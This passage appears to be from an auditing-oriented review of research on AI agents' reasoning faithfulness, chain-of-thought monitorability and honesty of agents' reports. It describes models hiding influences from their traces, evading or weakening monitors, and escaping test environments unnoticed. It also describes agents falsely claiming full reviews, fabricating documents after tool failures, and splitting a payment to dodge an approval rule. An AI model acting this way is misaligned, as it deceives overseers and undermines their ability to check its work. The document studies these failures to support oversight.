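In the planted-cue test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue that favours one answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Among the answers that change to the one the cue favours, they measure the share whose written reasoning mentions the cue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this test, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied it to newer models. In both studies, models sometimes followed a cue without mentioning it in their reasoning.

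Suppose a model answers 200 questions and the remark changes 50 of its answers to B. If the trace mentions the remark in 20 of those 50 cases, the score is 40%. In the other 30, the trace gives other reasons for B, although the model chose B only after somebody suggested it. The 150 unchanged answers don't count, because the remark had no visible effect on them.

The score can mislead when used to compare models. Suppose another model changes only 10 of its 200 answers and mentions the remark in 2 of them. It scores 20%, half the first model's score, but an auditor would probably prefer it because it leaves the remark's influence unmentioned in only 8 answers, compared with 30 for the first model.

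The score should also account for chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If 10 of the first model's 50 answers would have switched to B anyway on a second attempt, the remark did not cause those 10 switches, and their traces should not mention it. Excluding them makes the score 20/40, or 50%. To make this correction, researchers need repeated runs without the cue.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

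In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model answer from the altered version. A changed answer means the model was using the text. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the missing or corrupted part and may have settled on its answer before writing any of it.

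With the invoice agent, a researcher could change "above €25,000" in the trace to "below €25,000". If the agent still asked a manager for approval, that sentence did not prompt the request. However, the test provides little evidence about omissions, because an agent could depend on every line of its trace and still leave out the supplier's email that also influenced it.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches tests to the ways a trace can be unfaithful. Cue tests check for reasons that the model made up after reaching its answer. Cutting or corrupting the trace can reveal text that works only as scaffolding, where the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing but the words don't express that computation. A model may also encode its real reasoning in its choice of words. Researchers test for this by paraphrasing the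 trace and checking whether the model does worse, since a change of wording that keeps the meaning should make no difference. No single test detects all of these failures, and Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results for a full set.

Cue tests have also become less informative as models have improved, because the tests need hints to change a model's answers, and hints change stronger models' answers less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. If hints change only 3 of a new model's 200 answers, its faithfulness score depends on only three reasoning traces. The paper quotes Anthropic's admission in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness.

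### Cues that arrive through a tool

The early cue tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent gets most of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested whether the cue's location matters. They gave 15 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each of the 5,000 test cases also contained evidence of the user's leanings, such as being liberal or conservative.

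The researchers put the evidence either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with identical wording. They also varied its form, using either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

They also set a stricter standard than a mention. A trace can note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without recording any decision to fit the answer to the user. Gema and colleagues therefore counted how often the trace stated that decision, among answers that followed the user's preference. They call this the verbalized commitment rate, VCR. With CFR as the share of all cases in which the answer followed the preference, the share with no recorded decision is

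UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

If a model follows the preference in half of all cases and records the decision in 60% of those, UAR is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. In the earlier comparison of two models, UAR is 15% for the model with 30 unmentioned influences and 4% for the one with 8, which matches how an auditor would rank them.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo seldom followed preferences it got from a tool, which makes its large gap less concerning. But UAR was also higher for tool results on every model, by 3 to 21 points.

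Instructions did not reliably narrow the UAR gap. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models disclosed less in their traces about evidence in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

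The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons. A language model judged the traces, and a second judge from another company confirmed the main findings but found more recorded decisions for every model. Each question had two sides, so some answers would have matched the user's preference by chance. The researchers reduced this effect by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence. They wrote the tool call themselves and let the model continue from its result. The models also gave opinions instead of taking actions.

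Even so, the result is bad news for anyone auditing agents. In the experiment, traces recorded the model's decision least often when information reached the model through a tool and the model had to infer what it implied. Both conditions held for the invoice agent, which used a tool to open the supplier's email requesting payment on Tuesday and had to work out what the request meant for the payment date.

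### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues avoided planted cues altogether. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might judge from a patient's profile whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will judge another patient whose profile differs in one or two features. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

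NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation removed 9 of a possible 30 points of error, and NSG is 0.30. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictor less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is some evidence that models have information about their own decisions that an outside reader lacks. The main test used explanations written for a user, so it is evidence about rationales, but reasoning traces led to the same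 conclusion.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight. Its explanation was that it would not take active measures when equal numbers were at risk. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

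This is the closest evidence so far to the track record that ISA 500 suggests checking for managers' stated intentions. If an agent's explanations usually predict what it does next, an auditor has some reason to give them weight. But an explanation can score well by describing the model's general habits without identifying what caused a particular answer. The tested tasks, yes-or-no judgements on short profiles, were also much simpler than a payment run.

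*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, is more sceptical. It argues that models' explanations of themselves probably don't come from genuine introspection, and that existing tests are poorly suited to these explanations because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per input, so if a model explained its rule honestly and then broke it in the next case through random variation, its explanation would count as misleading. Such noise would usually make explanations look less useful than they are, so it casts more doubt on the 5–15% figure than on the finding that explanations help.

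### When a model has to write its reasoning down

There is a separate argument that traces should be informative for some tasks, whatever a model's habits. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it produces. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, so a reader sees material that the answer depends on. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several leading laboratories, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, called this a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

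The argument applies only to tasks that the model cannot do without writing, and there are fewer of those for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics without letting it write any working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports AISI's estimate that Astra can solve half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that the estimate for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

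AISI's later report, published in December, gave a higher figure. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article on the report, the figure was about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the earlier models tested. By either estimate, the range of problems that Astra can solve without leaving any written reasoning is several times larger than that of the previous generation.

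The argument still holds for harder problems. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed to write down. An agent planning a long, intricate fraud would probably still leave evidence in its trace.

Most of what an auditor wants to know about the invoice agent is much simpler than that. To get round the approval rule, the agent only has to notice that half of €48,200 is less than €25,000. Models could do that arithmetic without writing out the steps long before Astra. So if the trace reveals why the agent split the payment, it is because the model tends to write such things down even when it doesn't need to, and training can change that tendency.

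### The decline in monitorability in 2026

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can tell whether a model is doing something of concern. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses a wider definition that also covers what a reader can learn from actions, outputs and other evidence.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI called it good news that models were poor at controlling what their reasoning traces contained. OpenAI later disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in the system card for Astra.

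The finding comes from a set of tests in which a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced the answer, which theorem the model used, or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The monitor reads the trace alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. Its score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, which *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) calls g-mean². A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and correctly clears 90% of the remaining cases scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero.

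When the monitor read only the trace, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed in several tests when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but it remained in two others. In one of those two, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but the traces gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion.

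Astra's actions and outputs, however, were easier to monitor than Sol's. On the questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement in faithfulness. Astra was also easier to monitor in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, because it hid them less skilfully. When the monitor had access to everything, it still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

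OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its public summary of the launch, stressed that the company's findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That is true of the evasion results, but nobody had asked Astra to hide anything in the tests above. OpenAI also reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, but a model can behave better than its predecessor and still leave less evidence of why it acted.

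AISI's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. When told what its reasoning should look like, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, though its control weakened over long stretches of reasoning. Its traces were also more compressed. AISI could generally follow them but found more unclear phrases. AISI did not test whether Astra used these abilities to evade a monitor.

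In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied what affects two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: reasoning without text and controlling the content of its written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, could increase its control over its written reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Better text prediction is a central aim of building a larger model, so a developer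 could hardly give it up to keep the written reasoning informative.

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some had weakened faster than AISI expected. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and at escaping weakly protected test environments without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. How often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use matters more to an auditor than these test results, but the report has no data on it, as 凤凰网科技 notes.

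The trend is less clear at other companies. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for trace length. Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version, while its scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving. The companies use different tests, mostly on private systems, so nobody can rank their models from these disclosures.

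### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

A trace can be unfaithful and still expose misconduct. Suppose the invoice agent splits a sum to avoid asking for approval, but its trace says "Two payments of €24,100 will clear faster". A monitor given the €25,000 approval rule can still flag the plan. Conversely, a monitor can miss the true reason if the trace gives it in shorthand the monitor cannot follow, or in one line among thousands.

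Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, illustrate the distinction with two experiments. In one, a small DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the step of identifying a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is weak evidence that the written step had something to do with how the model reached its answer.

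Li and colleagues then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace and the reference answer, and asked it to judge whether each analysis was correct. The jury's accuracy was 42%, lower than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across three tested models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Because the jury had all the information it needed, its failure is not evidence that the traces were unfaithful.

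In the other experiment, the monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that appealed to authority, though on a small set of cases. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. It remained unknown whether the traces were faithful.

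Gema and colleagues ran a similar check on a larger scale. Their monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged whether an answer had been tailored to the user's preference. It scored tailored answers higher than untailored ones 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the reasoning trace to the rest of the transcript raised this rate by 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool.

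An auditor who only wants to know whether an agent broke a rule can rely on a monitor that detects violations. To find out why the agent broke it, she needs the agent's stated reasons to be faithful, and a monitor's good detection rate does not show that they are.

### Summaries in place of raw traces

Most of these experiments used raw traces, which researchers can get by using an open-weight model or working for the developer. An organisation that rents a model from a developer often receives only a summary of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman explain that developers are reluctant to release raw traces because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some developers have given outside evaluators access to raw traces under agreed terms, but an ordinary customer's auditor is unlikely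 to get the same access.

Li and colleagues rank the available material by how close it is to the model's computation, starting with internal activity, then the raw trace, the summary and the explanation written for a user. They argue that each step can lose information or add distortions. A summary may leave out hesitation, abandoned ideas and corrections, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. A published faithfulness score for a model's raw traces therefore does not show how faithful the summaries in a customer's files are.

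During its tests of Astra, AISI found that OpenAI's interface for users did not consistently supply summaries of the model's reasoning. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% were missing. AISI warned that if this continued in normal use, it could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries. An organisation that intends to keep reasoning as evidence should at least check how many of its agent's steps have any reasoning recorded.

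### What the invoice rationale can prove

An intact log proves that the agent gave the rationale "Matches purchase order, due Friday" when it paid, but not that it paid on Tuesday because of the due date. A summary of the trace that contained the same two points would add little evidence, since the same model produced both texts and could have omitted the supplier's email from either.

An auditor learns more when a trace contains an admission than when it doesn't. Suppose the trace for the two smaller payments contains the sentence "Splitting the amount avoids the approval step". The payments that followed fit that sentence, so the auditor has good evidence that the agent worked around the rule. If the trace or summary she reads doesn't mention the limit, she learns very little. The model may have split the payment for an innocent reason, avoided the limit deliberately without writing that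 down, or written it in a passage that the summary left out.

She can learn more by rerunning the agent with and without the supplier's request. Suppose it pays on Tuesday in 17 of 20 runs with the request in the email, and in 2 of 20 without it. The request then clearly affects the payment date, whatever the agent wrote in its rationale. Because the reruns show how the agent behaves in general, they make the request the likely cause of the original Tuesday payment but don't prove it.

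The auditor can check the split payment the same way, by raising the approval limit to €100,000 in a test copy of the firm's systems, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the agent now sends the €48,200 in one payment. A firm that stored only the agent's reasons, and not its inputs, couldn't run either test.

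## Experiments on whether agents report truthfully what they did

Researchers can check an agent's account of its actions directly against the harness's log, but they cannot check its stated reasons that way. To check what it reports about results, they need another source. For example, a log can show that an agent requested a refund, but only the payment system's records show whether the customer got the money. An agent can also be honestly mistaken about a result.

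### Reviews with unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. In the three code tasks, the agent audits a billing service's security (100 files), reviews a company's cloud infrastructure settings (100 files), or decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two involve 240 mathematical proofs awaiting sign-off and 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The researchers broke no tools, withheld no files and put no pressure on the agent. They asked it to say how it had scoped its review.

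They tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, a program searched the agent's tool outputs for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if even one such line appeared, so an agent that saw one line of a long proof got credit for the whole proof. Even under this lenient rule, at least one file went unread in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, then read the agent's deliverable and the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had disclosed the gap.

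| Coverage and disclosure | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not disclosed | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, full review claimed | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

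The 67.9% figure applies only to these five tasks. The researchers deliberately made it hard to be thorough, using large folders and scattering evidence across files, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Repeating a task 20 times shows how much a model's results vary on that task, but not how agents behave on other work.

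False reports may largely disappear on easier tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave coding agents small repositories and one-line instructions, with a tempting shortcut in each. In 12 runs, most of the fourteen set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so twice.

### Why the measure ignores intent

The researchers identify overclaims by comparing the agent's final response with its context, which is the text available to the model, including everything its tools have returned. They need only the agent's statement and the record of its tool calls.

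Sonnet 5 may have lost track of which proofs it had opened, written a sentence that such reports usually contain, or meant to mislead. In each case the statement is false and misinforms readers who rely on it equally. This is true even if the brief was good, since an agent can overclaim and still reach the right conclusion. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they did not test this.

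The judge's reading of the agent's wording is the less certain part of the measurement. When the researchers had the same model judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were over whether the agent had claimed a full review or merely failed to mention the gap, so the overall share of misleading runs barely changed. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could be making the same mistake every time. Its task was easier than that of most model judges, because a program had already established which files the agent had not touched.

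### Omissions made of true statements

An agent can mislead without writing anything false. In the release task, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and listed the routes and workers it had traced. Every number was correct, but the agent had never opened 85 of the 221 modules, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "evaluated" 210 backlog items after opening 24 of the 519 documents that described them.

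These undisclosed gaps are a measurable form of selective reporting. Checking each sentence of the agent's report against the log would not expose them, because each sentence matches the log. The researchers could detect them only because they had a complete list of the files the agent was supposed to read. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a list of every invoice due that week.

Models differed in how they misled. In its 61 incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 admitted that its review was incomplete 25 times and falsely claimed a full review the other 36 times. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but didn't mention the gap in 54. A firm that checked reports only for false statements would therefore have judged Grok the most honest model.

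In one run on the proofs, Opus 5 gave a better report by admitting what it had not read. It said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, described how it had checked the others, and called 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Admissions also seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' reports with their records. The records did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion, and they contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, and an agent can admit one gap while leaving out another. Still, an auditor with limited time should probably spend more of it on reports of success.

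### Defects missed behind a claim of full review

Each task in OverclaimBench contained one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full payment-card numbers or a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs that touched every file.

Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so falsely claiming a full review did not itself cause the misses. Runs in which the agent admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, partly because many of them were on the proofs, where defects were harder to spot. But readers of those runs knew that somebody still had to check the rest, while a reader who believed the false claim had no reason to look again.

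In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. Some agents also missed defects in text they had read. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof and asked it to sign off, in the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in corrected form, apparently without noticing the change, and then certified that every step was justified. A log that shows an agent opening a document is therefore good evidence that the model had access to the contents, but weak evidence that it checked them.

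### Delegating work to subagents

Some agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. This should help with long reviews, because each subagent has less to read. To test this, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT-5.6 models through the five tasks again, 600 times with subagents required and 600 times with subagents forbidden.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
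|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average per run | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the reviews and left far fewer incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all reviews to about 31%. But the agents were no more candid about the reviews that stayed incomplete. The share of these that were misleading rose for all three Claude models, and was above 90% for the GPT models with or without delegation. Admissions that a review was incomplete fell faster than misleading reports, from 66 to 12.

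The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% does not prove that subagents make a main agent less honest. Reviews that stay incomplete despite extra help may differ from the rest, for instance by having smaller gaps that are easier to overlook, and Claude Opus 5 had only six such reviews. Delegation could still make a main agent's reports less accurate, because it has to describe work that it did not do, often from a subagent's summary. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. An auditor checking such a report also needs the subagents' logs. The command-line products stored these logs differently, and the researchers had to collect them before they could measure coverage.

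### Reports after a tool has failed

An earlier group of experiments provoked false reports by making the task impossible. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with one of five obstructions: a broken file reader, a file without the needed information, an unreadable file beside a readable one with a similar name, a missing download tool, or a document that did not exist. They define the failure they were looking for as

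Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of what it did. Φ is 1 if its input indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure, so the inequality holds when the report indicates success but the record indicates failure. In practice, GPT-5 judged each final response against the obstruction the researchers had planted.

When the file reader was broken, the agents failed to mention the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the similarly named file was available, they answered from it without saying so in 53.6% of cases. When the document did not exist, they wrote one themselves and passed it off as the download in 45.0% of cases. GPT-5 never did this, but when only the download tool was missing, it did not disclose the failed download in 72.5% of cases.

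These models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of the answer format is more likely to last. Many tasks with a broken reader or an unhelpful file required the agent to pick one of several options or fill in a fixed structure. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models, the share of answers that did not report the problem fell from an average of 90% to 57.5%.

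Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They showed each model a user's request and a tool failure, and people scored the replies. Without special instructions about reporting, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3 almost never falsely claimed success when the request was neutral or merely urgent. When the user insisted that they choose from fixed answers, they falsely claimed success 85.0% of the time. The requests in each group concerned different tasks, so the wording may not account for the whole gap, but Guo and colleagues saw a large effect when they removed the format requirement from the same tasks. If the invoice agent has to record each delivery check as "passed" or "failed", the firm should expect some entries for checks that never happened. Adding a third option, "not done", would make a true answer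 possible.

Whether agents report a failure honestly also depends on how clearly their tools signal it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances with a tool that never returned a usable one. When the tool returned an error status, none of the replies were dishonest. When it returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out, 45.3% were. Replies counted as dishonest if they invented a value, presented the unusable content as the answer or gave a false excuse, so not all of them contained an invented number. A clear error message isn't always enough to prevent dishonest replies, since the broken tools in the study by Guo and colleagues also returned error messages.

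### False success on ordinary tasks

Agents also fail at tasks that nobody has obstructed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 existing records from tau2-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers, and compared the agent's closing message with the final state of the database. One airline agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database had no record of this.

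In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failed conversations ended with the agent falsely claiming success, compared with 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the outcome independently, which may have kept the agents' claims accurate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one set of tasks with 15 false claims of success. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, agents marked 75.8% of their failed tasks as successful. That figure covers only two agent designs, older models, and runs in which the agent recorded a status.

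All these rates are shares of failures, but an auditor usually starts from a claim of success and wants to know how likely it is to be false. The two figures can differ widely. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tested coding agents on controlling robots, Codex claimed completion in 70.9% of the episodes it failed, but only 21.8% of its completion claims were false because it succeeded in most episodes. In Advani's customer-service records, false successes were about half of the airline and retail failures but only 6% of all conversations. A claim of success is more likely to be false on harder work. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 32% of clear completion claims came from runs that had not achieved every required outcome.

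An agent may falsely claim success out of carelessness, without having noticed any sign of failure. In the robot tests, a fresh model could spot 80.9% of Codex's failures from the final images, but Codex made 92.1% of its completion claims without checking again. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed tasks by one agent running on Kimi K3. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them and claimed in all 35 that it had verified every requirement. In three cases, it had noticed a discrepancy and blamed something other than its own work.

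Some recent models do recognise their failures. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra correctly reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 14 of 38 in one harness and 12 of 41 in another, though it ended some attempts without saying whether it had succeeded.

### Pressure and incentives

Other experiments give the agent a reason to misreport. Smyth and colleagues report that SPADE-Bench, by Bu and colleagues, puts agents under pressure and compares each agent's declared plan with its later tool calls. However, a departure from the plan is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false report, because an agent may have good reason to change the plan and may tell the user that it did.

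Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave agents 477 everyday tasks with added pressure, such as an order from a supposed authority, a threat to the agent's future use, or a corrupted file. A model judge then compared each agent's report with what the agent had done and seen by that point. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another wrote its own "return label", emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received a higher score for task completion as a result.

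The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%. Of the 414 deceptive runs that the judge could classify, 343 mainly involved a false statement and 69 mainly involved a concealed fact. Omissions made up a larger share of the misleading runs in OverclaimBench, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues counted a concealment only if the agent had already seen the fact it left out.

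*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much pressure increases deception. It has 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an inducement such as a reward, a threat, weak checking or a conflicting goal. Inducements raised the rate of deception for all nine models, by an average of 42 percentage points. On long tasks, the rate rose from 1.5% to 47.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.1% to 99.6% for Grok 4.5. A model that reports honestly under neutral instructions may therefore deceive much more often when its instructions reward a good result.

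Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but DecepEval's judge found it deceptive in 58.3% of the neutral long tasks. The two studies used different tasks and different judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5. Xu and colleagues had people check 100 of their judge's verdicts and found 97% agreement, so judging errors probably don't explain the whole gap. No single percentage describes how honestly a model reports, and a firm would learn more by testing its agent on its own kind of work.

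Models may also notice that they are being tested. When Xu and colleagues increased the inducements in a task from one to four, Opus 5's rate of deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that the heavier pressure made the manipulation obvious. Smyth and colleagues kept their prompts neutral partly for this reason, and argue that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the rates in OverclaimBench are too low. Testing whether they do requires records of real work.

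## What large samples of real agent sessions show

Studying real sessions avoids two weaknesses of the experiments, because the tasks weren't designed to provoke false reports and there is no test for the agent to notice. But without a known, planted failure, researchers have to work out from the log what happened. The large studies so far cover coding agents, because many programmers have published their sessions.

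### The SWE-chat corpus

Much of the evidence comes from one public collection, which Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. Open-source developers used Entire.io to record their sessions with coding agents and agreed to publish the recordings. The tool also links each session to the code the developer saved. Each recording includes the developer's requests, the agent's messages and its tool calls, so researchers can compare the agent's reports with its actions. The collection grew from about 6,000 sessions in its April 2026 release to almost 18,000 by September.

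These developers are early adopters who work in public, and about 69% of the sessions come from one product, Claude Code. The sample may also omit sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work and saved nothing, including some of the worst failures.

### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final report. They used a SWE-chat release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. A model split each final report into separate claims, such as "fixed the login bug". Simple rules, or a model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one tool call. Omission is the share of calls left unmatched:

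Omission = 1 − (tool calls matched to a claim) / (all tool calls)

Omission averaged 90.6% per session, so reports referred to 9.4% of actions, or about one in eleven.

The 9.4% figure is better evidence that final reports are short than that agents hide what they do, because much of it follows from the counting method. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one call, so a four-claim report on 59 calls can cover at most 7% of them, even if one claim describes many calls, such as "updated all twelve test files". The researchers also compared all of a session's tool calls with only its last message. Many sessions contain several requests, and the agent may have reported the earlier work in earlier messages.

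Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, which is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action it implied, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. They scored the list by F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed actions that match the log) with recall R (the share of logged actions that the list includes):

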